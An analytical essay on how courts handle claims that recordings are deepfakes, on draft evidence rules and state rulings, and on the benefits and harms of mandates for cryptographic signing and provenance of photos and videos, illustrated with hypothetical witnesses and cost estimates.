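Courts already have a good substitute for a signature if they have the phone a photo came from. Digital forensics examiner Lars Daniel recommends examining the device instead of the file in a February 2026 article, reproduced in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. A real photo sits in a camera roll among thousands of others, and the phone's records show when the file appeared and which app made it. Daniel considers this the only method that consistently works when authenticity is seriously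 disputed. He notes that the vast majority of photos submitted as evidence carry no provenance data, so a court that insisted on signatures today would exclude nearly all of them.

### Calling a real recording fake

In 2023 Tesla was defending a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose car had crashed in California while its Autopilot system was on. Huang's family wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements on the system's safety, including one he made at a 2016 conference. Tesla's lawyers said that Musk could not recall the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes. They offered no evidence that anyone had faked these recordings. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people say what they liked in public and then disown it. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions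 for up to three hours. The parties settled in 2024, before trial.

Even a weak accusation can take up a lot of a court's time. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a scuffle with casino security guards in Las Vegas said that someone had edited the footage to add speech he never uttered. His main evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police and the casino's owner had to submit sworn statements and a forensic report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

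Sometimes the accusation reaches the jury without any support. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal describes a case in which a court let a defence lawyer ask an agent whether a video was AI-manipulated, although the lawyer had nothing to support the theory. Judges can stop this, as in *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), where a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

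Court disputes over whether a recording is a deepfake still seem to be rare. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges, and 931 replied. Only 15 said anyone in their cases had challenged a recording as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen it once. The survey leaves out state courts, which handle most family disputes and ordinary crime. It also misses fakes that nobody challenged. The law student Audrey Mitchell, who reviewed the known cases, also found very few, but called their results "staggeringly inconsistent".

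### Two courts, two answers

Two state supreme courts disagreed in 2026 about how much an unsigned video needs behind it.

In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction and held that a woman's testimony about the details in a video was enough to authenticate it. The video, which she had received, showed a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) explains that the police never found the device or established the file's digital history. The defendant argued that the video could be a deepfake, but pointed only to publicity about the technology.

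New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took nearly the opposite view in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case over videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. It held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The furniture in them matched the real room, but the majority thought this proved little, since most fabricated videos "leverage" real details from real places. It also pointed to the technical skills of a person who had held the files. Judge Singas, dissenting, called the deepfake theory "patently baseless" and said the majority would now require an expert in video authentication whenever someone claimed a video was a deepfake.

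The majority was right that a matching room is weaker evidence than it used to be, as the fake clip of Evin prison showed. But a rule that discounts matching details makes it harder to admit the recordings that open-source investigators verify. If Nadia were dead or in hiding, a lawyer in New York who had only matched the buildings in her video to satellite images might fail to get it admitted. The court did not ask for a signature, but one would help most in cases like this.

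Canadian judges have received advice closer to Iowa's approach. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), the Council tells judges not to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, or to dismiss one without considering it. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage.

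### Who must show what

The federal committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) to settle this question. A party who says that generative AI fabricated a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the party offering the recording would have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

| Approach | What the challenger must show first | What the party offering the recording must show |
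|---|---|---|
| Current federal Rule 901 | No fixed amount | Enough for a reasonable juror to find it authentic |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it | Once challenged successfully, that it is more likely than not authentic |
| Iowa, *State v. Amyda* | Some evidence about this particular recording | Enough for a reasonable juror, including matching details |
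| New York, *Matter of M.S.*, as the dissent reads it | Nothing beyond the suggestion | That it is not a deepfake, probably through an expert |

In the survey, 82% of judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge said they would require some initial showing. But only eight of the 17 judges who described how they had handled a challenge had required a showing.

The second step could make signatures more important in court, although the draft never mentions them. Suppose the soldiers' lawyers run Nadia's compressed video through a detector, which wrongly flags it as AI-generated. If the judge accepts this as enough to open an inquiry, Nadia's side must prove authenticity to the higher standard. The committee's explanatory note says a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough at this stage, because a deepfake can fool someone who knows the person or place. This makes sense for a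 friend who recognises a voice on the phone, but much less for Nadia, who held the camera. A signed original could settle the matter quickly, while a witness with an unsigned video might have to hand over her phone or pay an expert.

### When the recording really is fake

The draft's higher standard is meant for cases like *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. The plaintiffs submitted what they said was video testimony from a real witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness spoke in a monotone, that her mouth didn't match her words and that she looked different in an authentic video. The metadata of one fake listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, although the plaintiffs' account required features that only much newer iPhones have. Kolakowski found that two exhibits were deepfakes and dismissed the whole case as a punishment.

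The fakes were crude, but Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits and couldn't determine whether they were authentic. She wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse them. Checking for a signature would have required few resources, but she could have inferred almost nothing from a missing one, since hardly any litigants' phones were signing video in 2025.

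In a federal case in Texas, an informant's false audiovisual evidence led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and the details came out only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The survey does not report whether AI was involved. The innocent person's case file recorded no dispute about the evidence, so a search of court rulings would have missed the case.

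### The rules that stalled

Neither federal proposal on AI evidence is close to taking effect. Draft Rule 707, which the committee published for comment in August 2025, covers AI output offered in place of expert testimony, such as a program's analysis of a video. It would apply to a detector's result on Nadia's recording but not to the recording itself.

Draft Rule 901(c) has never reached the public comment stage. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee decided in 2025 to hold the draft in reserve in case deepfakes became a problem. In an April 2026 memo, Daniel Capra, the law professor who advises the committee as its reporter, argued for publishing it, though he noted that even then it could not take effect before December 2028. In May the committee instead scheduled an October symposium and chose to study both drafts further, according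 to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). That month, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported a warning from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to tell whether recordings are genuine. The most recent account, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, nevertheless describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

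Judges are divided on whether to amend the rules on authenticity. Of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55% wanted amendments, compared with only five of the 15 who had faced one. The second group is small, but its answers suggest that the existing rules may be easier to work with than they look.

The law professor Ed Cheng argues that courts don't need a new rule. He expects jurors to trust recordings less as fakes become common, and to rely more on whoever presents them. He adds that pictures will keep some of their value as independent evidence if phone makers embed cryptographic marks. Capra replies that jurors may be fooled for years before they adjust, and that a general loss of trust would hurt real videos as much as fake ones.

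States can act sooner. A Louisiana law that took effect in August 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it, and penalises those who knowingly offer manipulated material without saying so. The law lets lawyers choose how to check, so it doesn't require a signature either.

### War crimes and the ICC

The ICC has no juries and few fixed rules about evidence. Its judges weigh how much an item proves against any harm it might do to a fair trial, and they do not have to find corroboration. They often admit material first and decide how much weight to give it at the end of the trial. They can therefore easily admit an unsigned video from social media and still give it little weight.

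In August 2017 the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a commander in Libya's Al-Saiqa Brigade, over the killing of 33 people in seven incidents in or near Benghazi. It was the first ICC warrant to rest largely on videos from social media, several of which appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to shoot them. Prosecutors also had witness interviews, internal orders and the brigade's own posts. A second warrant, in July 2018, concerned a video of ten more killings. This time the judges cited a forensic report that had found no trace of manipulation.

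A warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone committed a crime, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Gunmen killed Al-Werfalli in 2021, so no defence lawyer tested the videos at a trial. In the Congo trial, the judges convicted after seeing footage from a secure app, but they also had testimony.

### What a hash at collection protects

The Berkeley Protocol, the UN guide to open-source investigation, also sets out how to collect online material so that a court can rely on it later. An investigator who finds Nadia's video should:

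1. judge whether it is relevant, and whether someone is likely to delete it;
2. save the web address, the page's source code, an image of the whole page and the video file, with any metadata, comments and details of the uploader;
3. record who collected it, when and from which computer, and compute a hash of the file;
4. store an untouched copy, work only on duplicates and log everyone who handles the material.

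Suppose Nadia films a video on 3 June, a stranger posts it on 5 June, and an investigator saves and hashes it on 8 June. If the hash still matches at a trial in 2034, nobody has changed the file since 8 June. But if the stranger had cut the first ten seconds on 4 June, the investigator would have hashed the shortened version, and the hash would still match. A signature at capture would extend the protection back to 3 June, if the signed original survived.

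A hash can also cause confusion. If Nadia later produces the original from her phone, its hash will differ from the investigator's because the platform compressed its copy. A defence lawyer could present the difference as a sign of tampering, so the investigator needs to explain it and compare what the two videos show.

### Will jurors come to expect signatures?

No court in the rulings described here counted a missing signature against a recording. *Matter of M.S.* comes closest, because the majority wanted more proof than matching details, but it did not base its reasoning on a missing C2PA manifest. In *State v. Amyda*, a video whose recording device and history were unknown helped convict a man.

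Few phones sign their videos, so lawyers have had little reason to ask why a signature is missing. That could change after 2028. "Every new phone signs its videos, so why doesn't hers?" would be an effective question in cross-examination, and a lawyer could ask it without any evidence of fakery.

Research on the "CSI effect", the idea that television crime dramas lead jurors to demand forensic evidence, gives some indication of what might follow. In 2006 the Michigan judge Donald Shelton and two colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people called for jury duty. Some 46% expected scientific evidence in every criminal case, and 22% expected DNA evidence in every case. But in most of the survey's scenarios, people were willing to convict without scientific evidence if a victim or another witness testified. They were much less willing when the case was purely circumstantial. Fans of crime dramas had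 higher expectations but were not consistently more likely to demand scientific evidence. The researchers suspected that the spread of technology in everyday life mattered more than television.

If jurors treat signatures in the same way, Nadia would lose little by bringing an unsigned video to court and explaining it herself. The lack of a signature would do more harm to an anonymous video that investigators had verified by its ridges and shadows, because the evidence that it is authentic is circumstantial. The comparison is imperfect because the survey respondents read short written scenarios, while real jurors hear weeks of evidence and argue with each other. DNA can also help identify who committed a crime, whereas a signature only supports another piece of evidence.

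Jurors may also rely on signatures because they have few other ways to judge authenticity. The law professor Henry Zhuhao Wang and two colleagues question whether judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or even recognise when their own judgement is unreliable (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). If they can't, they could easily treat a valid signature as proof that the media is genuine and a missing one as a warning.

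A lawyer can reduce this risk by calling a witness to explain that Nadia's phone could not sign, or that the app she used removed the signature. A judge could give the jury a similar instruction. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) proposes new jury instructions to counter false claims that evidence is a deepfake, and one about missing signatures could be added. But Maura Grossman, a researcher who has proposed changes to Rule 901, told Thomson Reuters that too much warning could make jurors "question all evidence, even legitimate evidence". She added that jurors given no guidance might inspect videos with magnifying glasses.

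## Which kinds of mandate keep the benefit and limit the harm?

The most promising design is signing that is on by default and easy to decline. Platforms would also have to preserve signatures, and a missing signature alone wouldn't count against a recording. Compulsory signing would produce few more signed recordings than default signing, and it would take away the witness's choice. None of these measures verifies footage from someone who can't sign it, so that work would still require people and money.

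We can test each proposal against two hypothetical witnesses. Marta lives in a country with free media and uses a phone she bought in 2028 to film police beating a man. Idris films soldiers shooting at a crowd, using a 2021 phone that can't sign its recordings. His government has cut off the internet. When he gets a connection for a few minutes, he sends the clip to a cousin abroad through a messaging app that compresses it, and the cousin posts it.

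| Mandate | Marta | Idris | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI output only | Almost no change | Almost no change, unless a platform wrongly labels his clip | Several experiments, with small effects |
| Signing offered, off by default | Gains only if she switched it on beforehand | Almost no change | Little direct evidence |
| Signing on by default, with a way to decline | Gains | May lose if viewers expect a signature from him too | Marked pictures gain in experiments; nobody has measured the loss to unmarked ones |
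| Compulsory signing | Gains proof but can't refuse | May lose slightly more | None that it works better than a default |
| Platforms must preserve provenance | Gains, because viewers can check her signature | No direct gain, and may lose | Sound technically, untested on viewers |
| Platforms show only reliable results | Gains if her signature survives | Avoids a damaging notice | One experiment on damaged records |
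| A missing signature alone can't count against a recording | Protected if she declines to sign | Gains in court and on platforms | Untested |

### Labels on AI output

Labelling AI output has the widest political support of these mandates and probably helps witnesses least. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) lists no opponents of the bill, and TechNet, which opposed the camera rules in AB 853, offered to support it if it were amended. Industry's preference for voluntary adoption therefore seems to apply more to cameras and platforms than to AI output.

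Marta and Idris can't prove anything with a label on somebody else's fake. In the German Instagram experiment, such labels raised belief in unlabelled real photographs by only about two points out of 100. Partial compliance could remove even that gain. In a letter supporting SB 1000, WITNESS (2026) warned that if some AI content carries marks and similar content doesn't, the public will learn that marks are unreliable. WITNESS wanted AI companies to be able to cut off customers who remove the marks. The bill's final text, on CalMatters, requires a company that discovers a customer has removed them either to end the customer's licence or to notify the customer, who must then restore the marks or stop using the system.

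### Off by default, on by default or compulsory

An early version of AB 853 required devices to have features that "enable users to include provenance data", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If signing is off by default, Marta's recording of the beating is signed only if she turned signing on beforehand. Organisations plan ahead better than bystanders do, and a police department could turn signing on for all its body cameras at once, so the police recording might be signed when hers is not.

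The earlier example of a rich city shows how much the default matters. Suppose 70% of phones there can sign and 60% of signatures survive. The last column assumes even starting odds and no labels on fakes.

| Design | Owners who leave or switch signing on | Authentic recordings that arrive signed | Chance that an unsigned recording is authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by default | 5% | 2% | 49% |
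| On by default | 90% | 38% | 38% |
| Compulsory | 100% | 42% | 37% |
| On by default, and 95% of signatures survive | 90% | 60% | 29% |

The inputs are invented, but they illustrate why compulsory signing would bring too little benefit for the harm it risks. It raises the share of signed recordings by only four percentage points, because old phones and lost signatures account for far more unsigned recordings than refusals do. The additional signed recordings come from people who would otherwise have refused, some of them for their own safety. A government that wanted to trace recordings could gain more from compulsory signing than viewers would. Microsoft's researchers, WITNESS and the trade groups do not propose it.

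The last row shows a drawback of provenance. Preserving signatures helps Marta much more than compulsion would, but it also makes unsigned recordings in her city look more suspicious. It also hurts Idris if viewers wrongly apply her city's signing rate to his clip.

Users also need a usable way to decline a default. The May 2025 draft described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025) had two features that would have helped, the first-use notice and the indicator, but legislators cut both. CCIA (2025), a trade group for computer and communications companies, welcomed the governor's acknowledgement that the act needed refining, partly to protect privacy. But the follow-up bill, AB 2713, changed only the section on platforms.

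Restoring the notice and the indicator would probably cost manufacturers little. Legislators could also restore other companies' access to the phone's secure hardware, which would help witnesses who prefer a specialised app such as ProofMode.

Another California law may protect the choice Marta makes. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the governor signed AB 2561, which bars operating systems and apps from overriding a user's privacy setting without consent. If signing counts as a privacy setting, a software update couldn't switch it back on without her consent.

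### Recording how, not who

WITNESS wants provenance to cover how someone made and edited a recording, but not who did so. California's act partly follows this principle. It requires platforms to let users inspect "system provenance data", which it defines as data that nobody could reasonably connect to a particular user.

The final law has two gaps. It doesn't require platforms to keep personal provenance data, but it dropped the May 2025 draft's ban on keeping it. It also forbids platforms to knowingly strip a digital signature, which it defines as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the information. Suppose Marta posts a video anonymously without realising that her editing software signed it in her name. The platform might break the law by removing the signature to protect her, because the exception for personal information in the text on GovBuddy covers the duties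 to detect and display provenance but not the ban on stripping it. An amendment could let her ask the platform to remove the signature.

### Preserving provenance after compression

A ban on deliberate stripping doesn't stop routine cropping and compression from breaking the link between a video and its manifest. WITNESS reviewed manifests in circulation on major platforms and found that such breaks, with no replacement record, were among the most common ways files lost their provenance.

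WITNESS proposed that when an AI system crops or converts a marked file, it should create a new disclosure linked to the original one. The final text of SB 1000 does not include this. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms could similarly add manifests when they edit or transform media after upload. Requiring this would help Marta more than the present ban, which doesn't clearly oblige a platform to sign the compressed copy of her video.

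A broader version could also help Idris. If platforms signed a dated record of every upload, including unsigned ones, his cousin's post would carry proof that the clip existed by, say, two hours after the shooting. This would refute any claim that activists made the clip a month later, though it would not show that the clip is authentic. The record should leave out the cousin's name, and the display would have to make clear that the record came from the platform, not a camera.

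### What viewers and investigators see

Microsoft's advice to show the public only high-confidence results suits Idris fairly well. His clip would appear with no mark, as most recordings do now, and no notice that might alarm viewers.

The same rule could disadvantage Marta, because the public would see no mark on a compressed copy of her video, even if investigators could trace the copy to her manifest through a watermark. Young and colleagues explain why companies can't open watermark readers to everyone: an attacker could keep altering a file and testing it until the reader gave the wrong answer. But restricting access would let companies decide who counts as an investigator. Several of the analysts who located the Cameroon killing were volunteers, and a rule that gave access only to large newsrooms would have excluded them.

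Young and colleagues also consider what to do if viewers grow suspicious of unsigned media. Checking tools might then show a notice when they can't establish a file's provenance, and investigators might need other evidence, for example when citizens film atrocities without provenance tools. These measures are meant to protect people like Idris, but Feng and colleagues' experiment on incomplete records suggests that the notice could hurt him. Platforms should test its wording on viewers before adopting it, and until then leave unsigned recordings unmarked as far as the law allows.

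A mark such as "signed by a camera" would be more accurate than "real", which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), and wouldn't imply that Idris's clip is fake. Golaszewski and colleagues want clearer public statements about what C2PA can and can't do, and suggest connecting it to fact-checking services and to the original sources of files. If investigators had verified Idris's clip, a link to their findings would help him more than any change to cameras.

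### When a missing signature may count

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a manifest as evidence "when present and silent when absent". WITNESS more carefully says that people should not "automatically" discredit content without provenance. That wording allows for cases where a missing signature is informative, such as when someone presents a file as the untouched original from a phone that signs everything.

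A workable rule would therefore say that a missing signature *alone* is not evidence of fakery. It could apply in several places:

- A judge could not exclude a recording only because it was unsigned, and could stop a lawyer from suggesting fakery on that basis alone.
- A platform could not bury a recording or attach a warning to it only because it had no provenance data.
- A newsroom or human rights body could adopt the same policy for material that people send it.

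Idris benefits most from this, as does Marta if she turns signing off. Forgers benefit a little, because some honest doubts about their files would need further support. That drawback is small if investigators can still ask about the device and how the file reached them.

The court rule is the easiest to write, since American federal courts already admit unsigned recordings. A rule about platforms might not survive a legal challenge. The Assembly committee notes that courts have blocked two California laws on election deepfakes, one of which required large platforms to remove or label content. No law can control what viewers conclude, even if someone explains the rule to them.

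### Repair first or regulate first?

Golaszewski and colleagues want their proposed repairs made before any policy or regulation relies on C2PA. They warn that people may otherwise trust false content and dismiss legitimate content, such as a video from Marta with an expired certificate or a replaced timestamp.

Young and colleagues at Microsoft would raise legal demands gradually, as the technology becomes ready for wide use. Like Golaszewski and colleagues, they object to laws that assume more than the tools can deliver. In the meantime, they want wider use of signing alongside better displays and secure hardware, whereas Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until it is fixed.

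The trade groups go further and oppose a fixed legal duty. TechNet (2025) argued that rigid mandates would undermine the standards companies were developing together, and that a default was impractical for devices sold to businesses. The Consumer Technology Association's members expected that complying with an earlier draft of AB 853 would range from extremely costly to impossible, with start-ups and smaller firms suffering most (CTA, 2025). The CTA letter gives no figures and predates legislators' concessions to industry.

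Voluntary adoption has produced real progress. Google put signing into the Pixel 10 without a law requiring it. But Apple and Samsung have taken different approaches, so Marta's protection depends on which brand she chooses. A mandate is most useful for getting companies to support a common standard that they might otherwise ignore.

The device rules don't start until 2028, which leaves time for a compromise. California could keep that date but accept only standards that require revocation checks and protected timestamps, rather than any widely adopted standard. According to SB 1000's findings, provenance technology is "still developing" and the law must adapt. Security conditions that don't name a particular technology would be consistent with those findings.

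### Paying people to verify recordings

Young and colleagues call a digital signature on the original the "only trustable protection" against claims that a real file is fake. This overstates the case, because investigators refuted the Cameroonian government's denials without one. But that investigation took three months, and a person in Idris's position can't count on anyone making that effort.

Alimardani and Rigot put safe witnessing before provenance. They recommend messaging apps such as Briar and Delta Chat, which can help people communicate when a state cuts the network, and archives that keep copies in several places, such as the Syrian Archive of war crimes. Both would help Idris more than a camera rule. A messaging app that sent his original file would keep the detail investigators need, and an archive would keep the clip if a platform removed his cousin's post. After the January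 2026 crackdown in Iran, the Human Rights Activists News Agency compiled a 1,350-page record of named people, which shows that extensive documentation can survive even when filming is dangerous.

The published accounts of the major investigations give staff numbers and durations but no budgets, so any comparison of costs is rough. Suppose an investigator costs $100,000 a year, including equipment and satellite images, and does two simple checks a day for 230 days. Each check then costs about $217. An investigation by four people working full-time for three months would cost $100,000. If all 20 people credited on the Bucha investigation had worked full-time for its eight months, it would have cost about $1.3 million.

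If signing added 50 cents to the cost of each of ten million phones, the same $5 million could pay for 23,000 simple checks or 50 three-month investigations. The investigations are clearly the better purchase for Idris, but signing is better for Marta because it can protect ordinary recordings that no investigator would ever examine.

Signing can also save investigators time. If 38% of the videos a team receives are signed, and each signed video takes a tenth of the usual time to check, an investigator who used to check two videos a day could check three. The number of unsigned videos among them would rise from about 1.2 to 1.9. But an editor on deadline could instead use the saved time to publish more signed clips, so funders who want to help people like Idris would have to reserve that time for unsigned ones.
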